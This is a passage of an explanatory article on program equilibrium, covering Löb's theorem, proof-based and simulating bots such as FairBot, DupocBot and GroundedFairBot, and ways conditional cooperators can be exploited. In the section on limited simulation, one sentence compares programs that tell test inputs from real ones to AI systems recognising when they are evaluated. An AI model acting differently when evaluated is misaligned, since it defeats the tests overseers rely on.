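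In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers guarantee everyone 9 pieces, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. Since two pirates can limit the third to 9 pieces, by the folk theorem full cooperation can be an equilibrium, and it is one when the programs share random numbers. If each program uses its own random numbers, the two punishers may fail to hire their lawyers at the same time.

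The proof that no simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation here depends on how deep their simulations go. If pirate 1 defects only when her program's simulations reach depth t or more, another pirate can detect this only if his simulations reach depth t + 1. Let t be the greatest depth that she reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose she defects whenever she reaches it. The other two can't deter her by defecting, because she would still average at least 10.5, so they must hire lawyers. She gains 4 when she defects and a lawyer is missing, and loses 1 when both lawyers are there. Even if pirate 3 always hires his, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time to make her defection unprofitable. But he could then defect whenever he reaches depth t + 1, and to deter him pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time,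 which contradicts the choice of t.

The proof does not cover programs that punish by never halting. Exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can reach without shared randomness is still unknown.

### Simulating the players together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a device that simulates the players together and shows them all the same result. The device wouldn't help if the simulated players had none of their own. Anyone who saw a simulation would then know that she was real and that nobody would react to her move, so she would defect whatever the simulation showed.

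In recursive joint simulation, the simulated players also have the simulation device. Each time players use it, the device runs a simulation with probability p, say 99%, and otherwise runs nothing, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Players who get no simulation act immediately. The others first see the moves in all the simulations nested below them. Only the real players' moves determine the payoffs, but a simulated player can't tell that she is simulated, and the players above her will see what she does.

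The resulting game is equivalent to a repeated game. The players in the deepest simulation act first, having seen nothing. The players one level up have seen one round, and the real players act last, so round k is the real one with probability p^(k−1)(1 − p). In an ordinary repeated game that continues after each round with probability p, players reach round k with probability p^(k−1). If they receive payoffs in every round, and all payoffs are multiplied by 1 − p to make them comparable to those of a single round, then round k also has weight p^(k−1)(1 − p). The players also have the same information in both games, so any given strategies have the same expected payoffs in both. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, and the folk theorem for repeated games applies to the simulation game with any number of players.

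Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma use grim trigger, and one of them has seen only cooperation so far. The chance that she is in the real game is 1 − p, however many simulations she has seen. If she defects in the real game, she earns 3. If she defects in a simulation, she causes mutual defection at every level above and earns 1. Defecting therefore earns her 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p on average, compared with 2 for cooperating, so she has no reason to defect if p is at least 1/2. At p = 0.99, defecting earns an average of 1.02.

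Philosophers disagree about how someone who might be any of several copies should assign probabilities to being each one. Kovařík and colleagues show that most of the proposed methods agree here, because each player knows how many simulations lie below her when she acts, and only one level in the chain has that number below it.

The equivalence also has drawbacks. If the device can run at most three simulations, a player who has seen three knows that she is real and defects. A player who has seen two can expect that defection whatever she does, so she defects too. The same reasoning applies to players who have seen one or none, so no one cooperates. Even without a limit, a player can use grim trigger to extort the other. She might defect whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten and demand that the other player cooperate even then.

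Whether real agents could tell a simulation from reality depends on the task. Kovařík and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob letting a trusted third party, Cecile, donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Alice and Bob give her programs whose only input is a list of donations from the nested simulations, so the programs have no other information about whether they are being simulated. If the programs had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build a convincing replica of the bank to simulate them.

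### The cost in computing time

When two GroundedFairBots play each other, most of the running time goes to passing the same "C" up a chain of simulations. Each player's program needs about 1/ε simulations on average, so making ε ten times smaller makes it run roughly ten times as long. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler, which translates and optimises code before it runs, could detect this pattern and skip the recursion. It could draw the length of the chain at random and compute what the chain would return. For two GroundedFairBots the result is always "C", so the compiler could skip the draw too.

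Programs that look at several earlier rounds take much longer to run, because each simulation reconstructs the rounds before it from scratch. With n players and T earlier rounds, such a program runs (n + 1)^T − 1 simulations. Three players and nine rounds require 262,143 simulations, but only 27 of them are different, one for each player in each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that for small ε the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite, and it then grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the players' rules are quick to compute.

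A program that proves its opponent will cooperate avoids this extra running time. Filan pointed out that recognising a copy of itself takes such a program only as long as one proof search, which doesn't depend on ε.

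## Can a program cooperate safely by proving what its opponent will do?

A program that searches for proofs doesn't need to run its opponent, so it starts no chain of simulations. The simplest program of this kind is FairBot:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with FairBot", PA):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

PA stands for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be encoded as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what programs do and about which statements PA itself can prove. FairBot's code refers to itself using the same technique as CliqueBot.

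FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because a proof that CooperateBot always returns "C" is easy to find. It defects against DefectBot, since PA has no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is hard to predict. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) describes asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, and most expected an endless regress between the two searches.

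### Löb's theorem

□p means that PA has a proof of p. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "□p → p" (if p is provable, then p is true), then PA proves p.

This is surprising because "if p is provable, then p is true" seems like something PA should be able to prove for any statement p. The theorem implies that PA can prove it only for statements it can prove anyway. Let p be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

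The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement Ψ that refers to itself:

1. Let Ψ be a statement equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then p".
2. Suppose PA proves Ψ. Then PA proves "if Ψ is provable, then p". It also proves that Ψ is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together these give a proof of p. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □Ψ → □p.
3. By assumption, PA proves □p → p. Combined with step 2, this gives □Ψ → p.
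4. But □Ψ → p is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
5. PA can therefore also prove □Ψ, and with step 3 it proves p.

To apply the theorem to FairBot, let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If p is provable, FairBot's search finds the proof and FairBot returns "C", which makes p true. This reasoning about the code can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves p. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished 2012 draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

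The same argument doesn't show that the programs defect, because FairBot's code doesn't make it defect when it finds a proof of defection. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation and defects only if its search fails.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programs differ. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From the code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so PA also proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and Löb's theorem gives "A and B". Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can therefore cooperate when they are written in different programming languages. Some FairBots that use different axioms also cooperate. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot assumes PA is consistent and the other assumes it is inconsistent, but they still cooperate because the proof needs only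 what the two systems have in common.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

FairBot cooperates with a program X only after finding a proof in PA that X cooperates with it. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, X does cooperate. No program can then defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, however well it predicts what FairBot will do.

Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. A player could gain by switching only if her new program earned 3, which would require it to defect while FairBot cooperated.

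The guarantee depends on the proof system being consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a FairBot that used one would cooperate with everybody.

### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Whether this is a fault is partly a philosophical question, since exploiting a program that cooperates with everyone may seem unfair. Barasz and colleagues reply that people too readily think of such programs as persons. Their example is someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can be arranged as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect her friends to reward the virus for not mutating. If the virus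 could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly, however, she would have a reason to bargain with it.

Critch and colleagues also suggest a practical reason to defect against CooperateBots. Doing so could drive them out of a population, which would leave DefectBots with fewer victims.

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed for this purpose, adds a second check:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
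    if (provable("opponent cooperates with PrudentBot", PA)
            and provable("opponent defects against DefectBot", PA_plus_1)):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot's first check is the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason.

The second check uses PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. This axiom is needed to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore means proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. The proof in PA+1 takes only a few lines. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent, which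 the extra axiom rules out. FairBot's search for a proof must therefore fail, so it defects.

FairBot thus passes the second check, and PA can verify this by checking a particular PA+1 proof. Each program then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, as with two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. PrudentBot also passes its own second check. To cooperate with DefectBot, it would need a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that there is none. Two PrudentBots therefore cooperate as well. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, FairBot and PrudentBot would both fail the second, and PrudentBot would defect against its own copy.

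PrudentBot can cooperate with more programs if its second check uses an even stronger proof system. Suppose its opponent is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Proving that this FairBot defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, so PrudentBot as defined above would defect against it. If the second check used PA+2, which adds that assumption, the two would cooperate. PrudentBot still couldn't be exploited, because the first check would still have to succeed.

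Barasz and colleagues show that a program can't avoid the test against DefectBot by looking only at how the opponent treats the program itself. Suppose that program X bases its choice only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then finds this proof and cooperates, and PA can prove that it does, just as it can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. X must therefore treat the two alike, so it cooperates with CooperateBot too.

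PrudentBot still fails to reach mutual cooperation with some programs that would cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of fair programs, WaitFairBot 1, WaitFairBot 2 and so on, each of which cooperates only if an additional condition holds. The condition is true, but proving it takes a stronger system for each successive program. They report that if a program of PrudentBot's general type defects against DefectBot, then beyond some point in the series it never reaches mutual cooperation with a WaitFairBot.

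### Limits on proof length

FairBot as described so far isn't really a program. No algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA proves it, so if no proof exists, the search may never end. A real program has to stop somewhere. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", stops at proofs of length k:

```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with DupocBot", max_length=k):
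        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is its mirror image:

```
def CupodBot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent defects against CupodBot", max_length=k):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

If k is too small, these programs can't prove even obvious facts. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects. With k = 1,000,000,000, or about 200,000 pages of text, Critch and colleagues expect the proof to fit in any reasonable proof system, so CupodBot defects.

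The limit seems to make cooperation between two DupocBots impossible. If each has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, the proof would be infinitely long. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% thought the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and both would defect.

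Critch showed otherwise by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough compared with log k, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

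The proof avoids the regress by using a self-referring statement, as the original theorem does. The same general argument is used for every k, with the value of k inserted. Writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits, which is only 40 when k is a trillion. As k increases, the proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and above some threshold it fits. Two DupocBots with the same sufficiently large k therefore cooperate.

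Critch's theorem depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to verify it internally. Critch and colleagues assumed that the new length is at most proportional to the original. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved, for their own proof system, that it grows at most like the sixteenth power of the original length. This weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are tiny compared with k.

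DupocBots can also cooperate when their search limits differ. Critch proved that two programs cooperate if each acts on a proof of the other's cooperation, has a large enough limit, and extends its search when the opponent's code is longer. But DupocBot defects if the opponent's code is so tangled that the proof is too long to find, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

Programs can also cooperate without being certain of each other's moves. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 1/2, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. At q = 0.99, these probabilities are 98% and about 98.01%.

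Computing time is a more serious obstacle. A program that searches for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs first try the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut helps less as the programs differ more from that standard case.

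### When Löb's theorem leads to defection

CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone and looks friendlier than DupocBot. But two CupodBots with the same large k defect against each other. Let p be "CupodBot defects against its copy". If the search finds a proof of p, CupodBot defects and p is true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p therefore has a proof short enough for each program to find, so both defect.

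Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions. Suppose two companies cooperate because neither has found evidence that the other will defect, but each would defect if it found some. Opening their procedures to each other could destroy their cooperation. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to first adopt DupocBot's policy of cooperating when they can verify that the other side will.

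Two other programs search for proofs about what would follow from their own actions. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It is unexploitable because, if the proof system is sound, it cooperates only when its opponent does. For large k, it cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues said that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which seems obvious, since CooperateBot never defects.

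Duclaux and colleagues found that this is wrong, and that DIMCID defects against every program, even a friendly one. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is almost a proof of that statement. "DIMCID defects" is therefore another self-fulfilling statement, and by Löb's theorem it is provable for large k, whatever the opponent does.

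### Which cooperative programs cooperate with one another?

Players who wanted to cooperate might still choose different kinds of program. Working mostly without limits on proof length, Oesterheld checked whether FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with one another, and found that every pair does if PrudentBot's second check allows for randomness. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

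FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, can cooperate with GroundedFairBot, which simulates its opponent. If PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, whether it does so outright or copies what it sees in simulation. PA can therefore prove that if GroundedFairBot's cooperation is provable, GroundedFairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because "if CIMCIC cooperates, GroundedFairBot cooperates" follows directly from GroundedFairBot's code.

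PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedFairBot, because GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so can't be proved to always defect against it. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with GroundedFairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, it defects, and GroundedFairBot cooperates only with probability ε. With θ = 0.95, for example, it would cooperate with a GroundedFairBot whose ε is 0.01 but not with one whose ε is 0.1. The players can therefore cooperate without agreeing on a program text or even a method, but a PrudentBot with a high θ can still reject a program that would have cooperated.

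Each pair is also a program equilibrium, as long as ε is at most 1/2.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they left the question open. Löb's theorem doesn't help, because neither program searches for a self-fulfilling statement. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot cooperates only if its own search fails. So to cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that another search of the same size fails.

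Critch and colleagues considered a way around this based on symmetry, but found a gap in the argument. Exchanging "C" and "D" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so one might expect the two programs to make opposite moves. But the exchange doesn't change the proof checker, and it might be easier to prove that a program cooperates than that it defects. For instance, if the system encoded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, proofs about one action could be longer than proofs about the other.

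Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system, S, that treats the two actions identically. S is PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that either the first is 0 and the second is 1, or the reverse. Every symbol counts as one toward the length of a proof. If you exchange the two action symbols throughout a proof in S, the result is a valid proof of the same length. A statement therefore has a proof within the limit exactly when the statement with the symbols exchanged does.

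Statements in S refer to programs through code numbers. Exchanging the action symbols wouldn't change an ordinary number, so a statement about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot after the exchange. Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by giving each program a name that contains the action symbols, so that exchanging the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

The solution then takes three steps:

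1. When you exchange the actions in both programs in a match, each search succeeds or fails as before, so each program's move turns into the opposite one.
2. Exchanging the actions in DupocBot against CupodBot gives CupodBot against DupocBot, which is the same match with the players' places reversed. CupodBot's move must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's.
3. Either DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects, or the reverse. The first is impossible, because DupocBot is unexploitable. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

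This holds for every k, so raising both programs' limits doesn't change the outcome. DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns 0. Both searches fail even though CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect, because neither fact has a proof of length k or less. The theorem is about S, and a proof system that treats the actions differently would need a separate argument.

For large k, the four simplest programs that do without simulation play as follows, with the row program's action first:

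| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote out their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code runs to about 159,000 lines, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove the theorem about how much longer a proof becomes when S verifies it internally. Lean checks each theorem, so nobody has to trust the agents. Apart from the existing library of logic that the code builds on, a reader has to examine only ten definitions.

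### What remains open

The Lean code covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against a copy of itself, and settles 69 of them. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its length limit, a statement that is true only because another proof search fails.

CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. No such proof exists for DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will, but it must prove in at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. A proof that checked them one by one would be far too long.

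A shortcut would be to use consistency. DupocBot's text is different from CupodBot's, so a proof that they were identical would lead to a contradiction. To rule out such a proof, it would be enough to show that no proof of roughly that length ends in a contradiction. Con(n) is the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Unlike the statement that S is consistent, Con(n) is provable in S for each particular n, because only finitely many proofs are that short. Whether the shortcut works depends on how long the proof of Con(n) has to be.

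Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that a proof of Con(n) can't be shorter than n^c for some fixed c greater than 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether about n symbols are enough is still an open question, which they call the bounded consistency problem. They prove that if DupocBot finds its proof against CupodTrollBot, a few more lines turn that proof into a proof of Con(n) for n just below k, with a total length only slightly above k. Showing that DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot for all large k would therefore also solve the bounded consistency problem.

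When a search for a proof fails, there isn't always an equally short proof that it failed. Consider a program that searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If S could always prove within k symbols that such a search fails and what the program does as a result, there would be a proof of at most k symbols that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

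The same problem affects the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues also left open. Both programs may cooperate, both may defect, or CupodBot may cooperate while CIMCIC defects, depending on which of two searches succeeds.

The original PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails. The bounded version that Duclaux and colleagues define makes both checks in S with the same limit k, so it has no stronger system to rely on. It still defects against CooperateBot and still can't be exploited. If the proof that a search fails fits within the limit, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. Otherwise, it defects against both. Duclaux and colleagues simulate populations of programs first on the assumption that such proofs don't fit, and then on the assumption that they do.

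## Which conditional cooperators can a simulating opponent exploit?

The game theorist Ken Binmore thought that rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play, in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote. Suppose a player obtains the text of her opponent's program before she chooses her own. She can test any program by running it against her opponent's, and then submit the one that earned most:

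```
def exploiter(opponent, candidates):
    def payoff(program):
        mine = run(program, opponent)
        theirs = run(opponent, program)
        return {"CC": 2, "CD": 0, "DC": 3, "DD": 1}[mine + theirs]
    return max(candidates, key=payoff)
```

The exploiter returns a program to submit, not a move. If either program uses random numbers, she runs the match many times and averages the results. With only three candidates, she would find these payoffs for herself, taking ε = 0.1 for GroundedFairBot and a large proof limit for DupocBot:

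| She submits | Against CooperateBot | Against CliqueBot | Against GroundedFairBot | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| An exact copy of the opponent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The simulating player exploits CooperateBot by submitting DefectBot, which leaves CooperateBot with 0. Against the other three, her best choice is a program that cooperates, and both players earn 2. Her advance knowledge even helps CliqueBot's owner, because she can copy CliqueBot's source code exactly.

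A longer list of candidate programs wouldn't help the exploiter, because each of these three programs forms an equilibrium with its own copy. GroundedFairBot is slightly less secure than the other two, since an opponent willing to give up 0.8 points can reduce its payoff from 2 to 0.9. If ε were 0.6, DefectBot would earn 2.2 against it, and the exploiter would choose DefectBot.

### The opponent's move and stand-ins for it

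Every conditional cooperator tests its opponent and cooperates if the opponent passes. To exploit it, a player needs a program that passes the test and defects anyway. DupocBot tests what the opponent does in the current match, so no such program exists. GroundedFairBot's test is almost as direct, since it runs the opponent on the same input the opponent receives in the real game.

Other programs test for something that usually accompanies cooperation, instead of testing the opponent's move itself. This is safe only if passing the test guarantees that the opponent cooperates. CliqueBot checks whether the opponent's source code is identical to its own, which is safe because two identical deterministic programs must make the same move.

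Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point for programs that may receive only partial information about their opponents. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move she wants. If both players have them, programs can sustain only the base game's pure-strategy equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

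Even DupocBot becomes exploitable when it has only partial information about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that receives a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs it can prove would cooperate have a total probability of at least α. If α is 0.8 and that total is 0.85, it cooperates even when the opponent turns out to be DefectBot.

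### Cooperating unless defection is proved

CupodBot treats the absence of a short proof of defection as a stand-in for cooperation. It is a poor one, because a program can defect without there being a short proof that it does. DupocBot exploits CupodBot in this way when they share the same limit. A player who knows the limit can also write a program for the purpose:

```
def SlowDefector(opponent):
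    if long_calculation() == known_answer:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

She has done the calculation beforehand, so she knows that the program always defects. A proof of this has to establish the calculation's result and, unless there is a shortcut, will be roughly as long as a record of the whole calculation. She can therefore choose a calculation long enough that the proof exceeds CupodBot's limit. CupodBot then cooperates, and she earns 3.

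The same program earns only 1 against DupocBot. Neither DupocBot nor CupodBot can prove anything useful about it, but DupocBot defects when its search fails, whereas CupodBot cooperates.

### Cooperating with whatever cooperates with a third program

JustBot, which Barasz and colleagues invented to illustrate this weakness, cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A short program exploits it:

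```
def OnlyFairBot(opponent):
    if opponent == fairbot_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

OnlyFairBot provably cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. But JustBot's text isn't FairBot's, so OnlyFairBot defects and earns 3.

JustBot and FairBot behave identically. Each cooperates with a program if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot therefore checks its opponent's move in the current match, while JustBot checks its opponent's move in a different match. OnlyFairBot can exploit this difference because it compares texts. Barasz and colleagues show that no program of the same general type as FairBot and PrudentBot can exploit JustBot, because those programs base their choices only on what can be proved about their opponents' moves and so treat JustBot and FairBot alike.

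An opponent can exploit such a test without singling out a particular program's text. Duclaux and colleagues study TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with its own copy, so it looks like a sensible conditional cooperator. Their OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot passes this test, so OBot cooperates with it, and TitForTatBot then cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot fails the test because it defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against it and earns 3.

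A program can safely test how its opponent treats a third program if it also requires a proof that the opponent cooperates in the current match, as PrudentBot does. DBot, another of Duclaux and colleagues' programs, requires no such proof and cooperates with any program that defects against DefectBot. DefectBot defects against everyone, including itself, so DBot cooperates with it and earns 0.

### Limited simulation

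A program that simulates its opponent can also avoid an endless regress by setting a time limit:

```
def TimedBot(opponent):
    move = run(opponent, my_source, max_steps=1000)
    if move is None:
        return default
    return move
```

The programmer has to decide what TimedBot does when time runs out. If the default is "C", an opponent can count to 1,001 before defecting. TimedBot stops the simulation and cooperates, and the opponent earns 3. If the default is "D", stalling gains the opponent nothing.

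However, the safe default of "D", which stops opponents from exploiting TimedBot by stalling, also prevents two copies of TimedBot from cooperating. Neither copy can finish simulating the other in 1,000 steps, because the other spends at least 1,000 steps on its own simulation, so both play the default. Copies that default to "C" would cooperate, but a slow defector could exploit them. DupocBot avoids this trade-off because Löb's theorem gives it a short proof that its copy cooperates, so it doesn't need to run the copy to the end.

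A programmer could limit the depth of the simulations instead of their running time:

```
def LevelBot3(opponent):
    return run(opponent, levelbot2_source)
```

Each LevelBot simulates its opponent against the LevelBot one level below, down to LevelBot0, which always cooperates. Two LevelBot3s therefore cooperate with each other. But LevelBot3 only tests how its opponent plays against LevelBot2, which is a different program. An opponent that defects against the exact text of LevelBot3 and cooperates with everything else will cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and earn 3. GroundedFairBot avoids this problem by stopping its simulations at random. It needs no counter in its text, so the simulated opponent faces the same program as the real one.

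A simulated move can differ from the real one even when the inputs are identical, either because of random draws or because the opponent can distinguish the two runs. For instance, a program that can read a clock could cooperate until the scheduled time of the match and defect afterwards. It would exploit GroundedFairBot if GroundedFairBot ran its simulation before that time.

Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing a program without looking at its code. The program's owner can change what it does on any input outside the test set without the tester noticing. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program can't tell test inputs from real ones. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the worry that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

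### Cooperating with similar programs

An obvious remedy for CliqueBot's fragility is to accept small differences between the texts:

```
def SimilarBot(opponent):
    if edits(opponent, my_source) <= 5:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here `edits` counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. SimilarBot still cooperates with a copy of itself that has an extra space. But a player can change the "C" in SimilarBot's text to "D" to get a program that always defects. That program is only one edit away, so SimilarBot cooperates with it and earns 0.

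Similarity is a better basis for cooperation if it measures how the two programs make their decisions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study players whose programs see only one number, which indicates how different they are. In the simplest case, each player chooses a threshold θ, and her program cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ. The perceived difference is

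|θ1 − θ2| + Z,

where Z is random noise, drawn separately for each program. Suppose Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the perceived difference never exceeds it, so both programs always cooperate.

If player 1 lowers her threshold by Δ, the difference between the programs grows by Δ. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability 1 − Δ. Player 1's own program perceives the larger difference too and also has a lower threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2Δ, as long as Δ is at most 1/2. With the payoffs used here, a player gains 1 from her own defection and loses 2 from the other player's. Player 1 therefore averages

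2 + 2Δ − 2Δ = 2,

and gains nothing. With this noise, two programs that share any threshold above 0 and up to 1 are an equilibrium, and so are two programs that always defect because neither has a threshold above 0.

Player 1 also loses nothing by deviating, and the deviation may greatly reduce player 2's payoff. At Δ = 1/2, player 1's program always defects and player 2's cooperates half the time, so player 1 still averages 2 points while player 2 averages only 0.5. If each player's cooperation gave the other 3 points instead of 2, player 1 would lose Δ by deviating, and the equilibrium would be strict.

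The shape of the noise matters more than its size, because if the noise doubles, the players can double their thresholds and get the same results. If the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because only a program that always cooperates is certain to cooperate with its own copy. With the payoffs used here and noise that has a single peak and can take any value, two programs are in equilibrium exactly when their thresholds are equal and no higher than the peak. If the noise is normally distributed, each program in such an equilibrium cooperates at most half the time, so the players' average payoff is at most 1.5.

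Programs that receive only a number measuring how different they are can, with a suitable measure, sustain every outcome in which each player earns at least her minimax value. Fully readable programs can sustain the same range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with a measure that is 0 for one chosen pair of programs and 1 after any deviation, which amounts to CliqueBot's test. More natural measures narrow the range. One result covers measures that treat the players alike, are lowest for copies and reveal little about very different programs. It applies to symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions. In these games, if one equilibrium is best for both players, it gives them equal payoffs, because a player who earned less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's program. Players who rely on similarity can therefore avoid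 some of the disputes over unequal splits that arise when programs can read each other's full text.

None of this protects a player whose opponent can look similar and still defect. The threshold programs can't do this, because they can only defect more by lowering their threshold, which also makes them look less similar.

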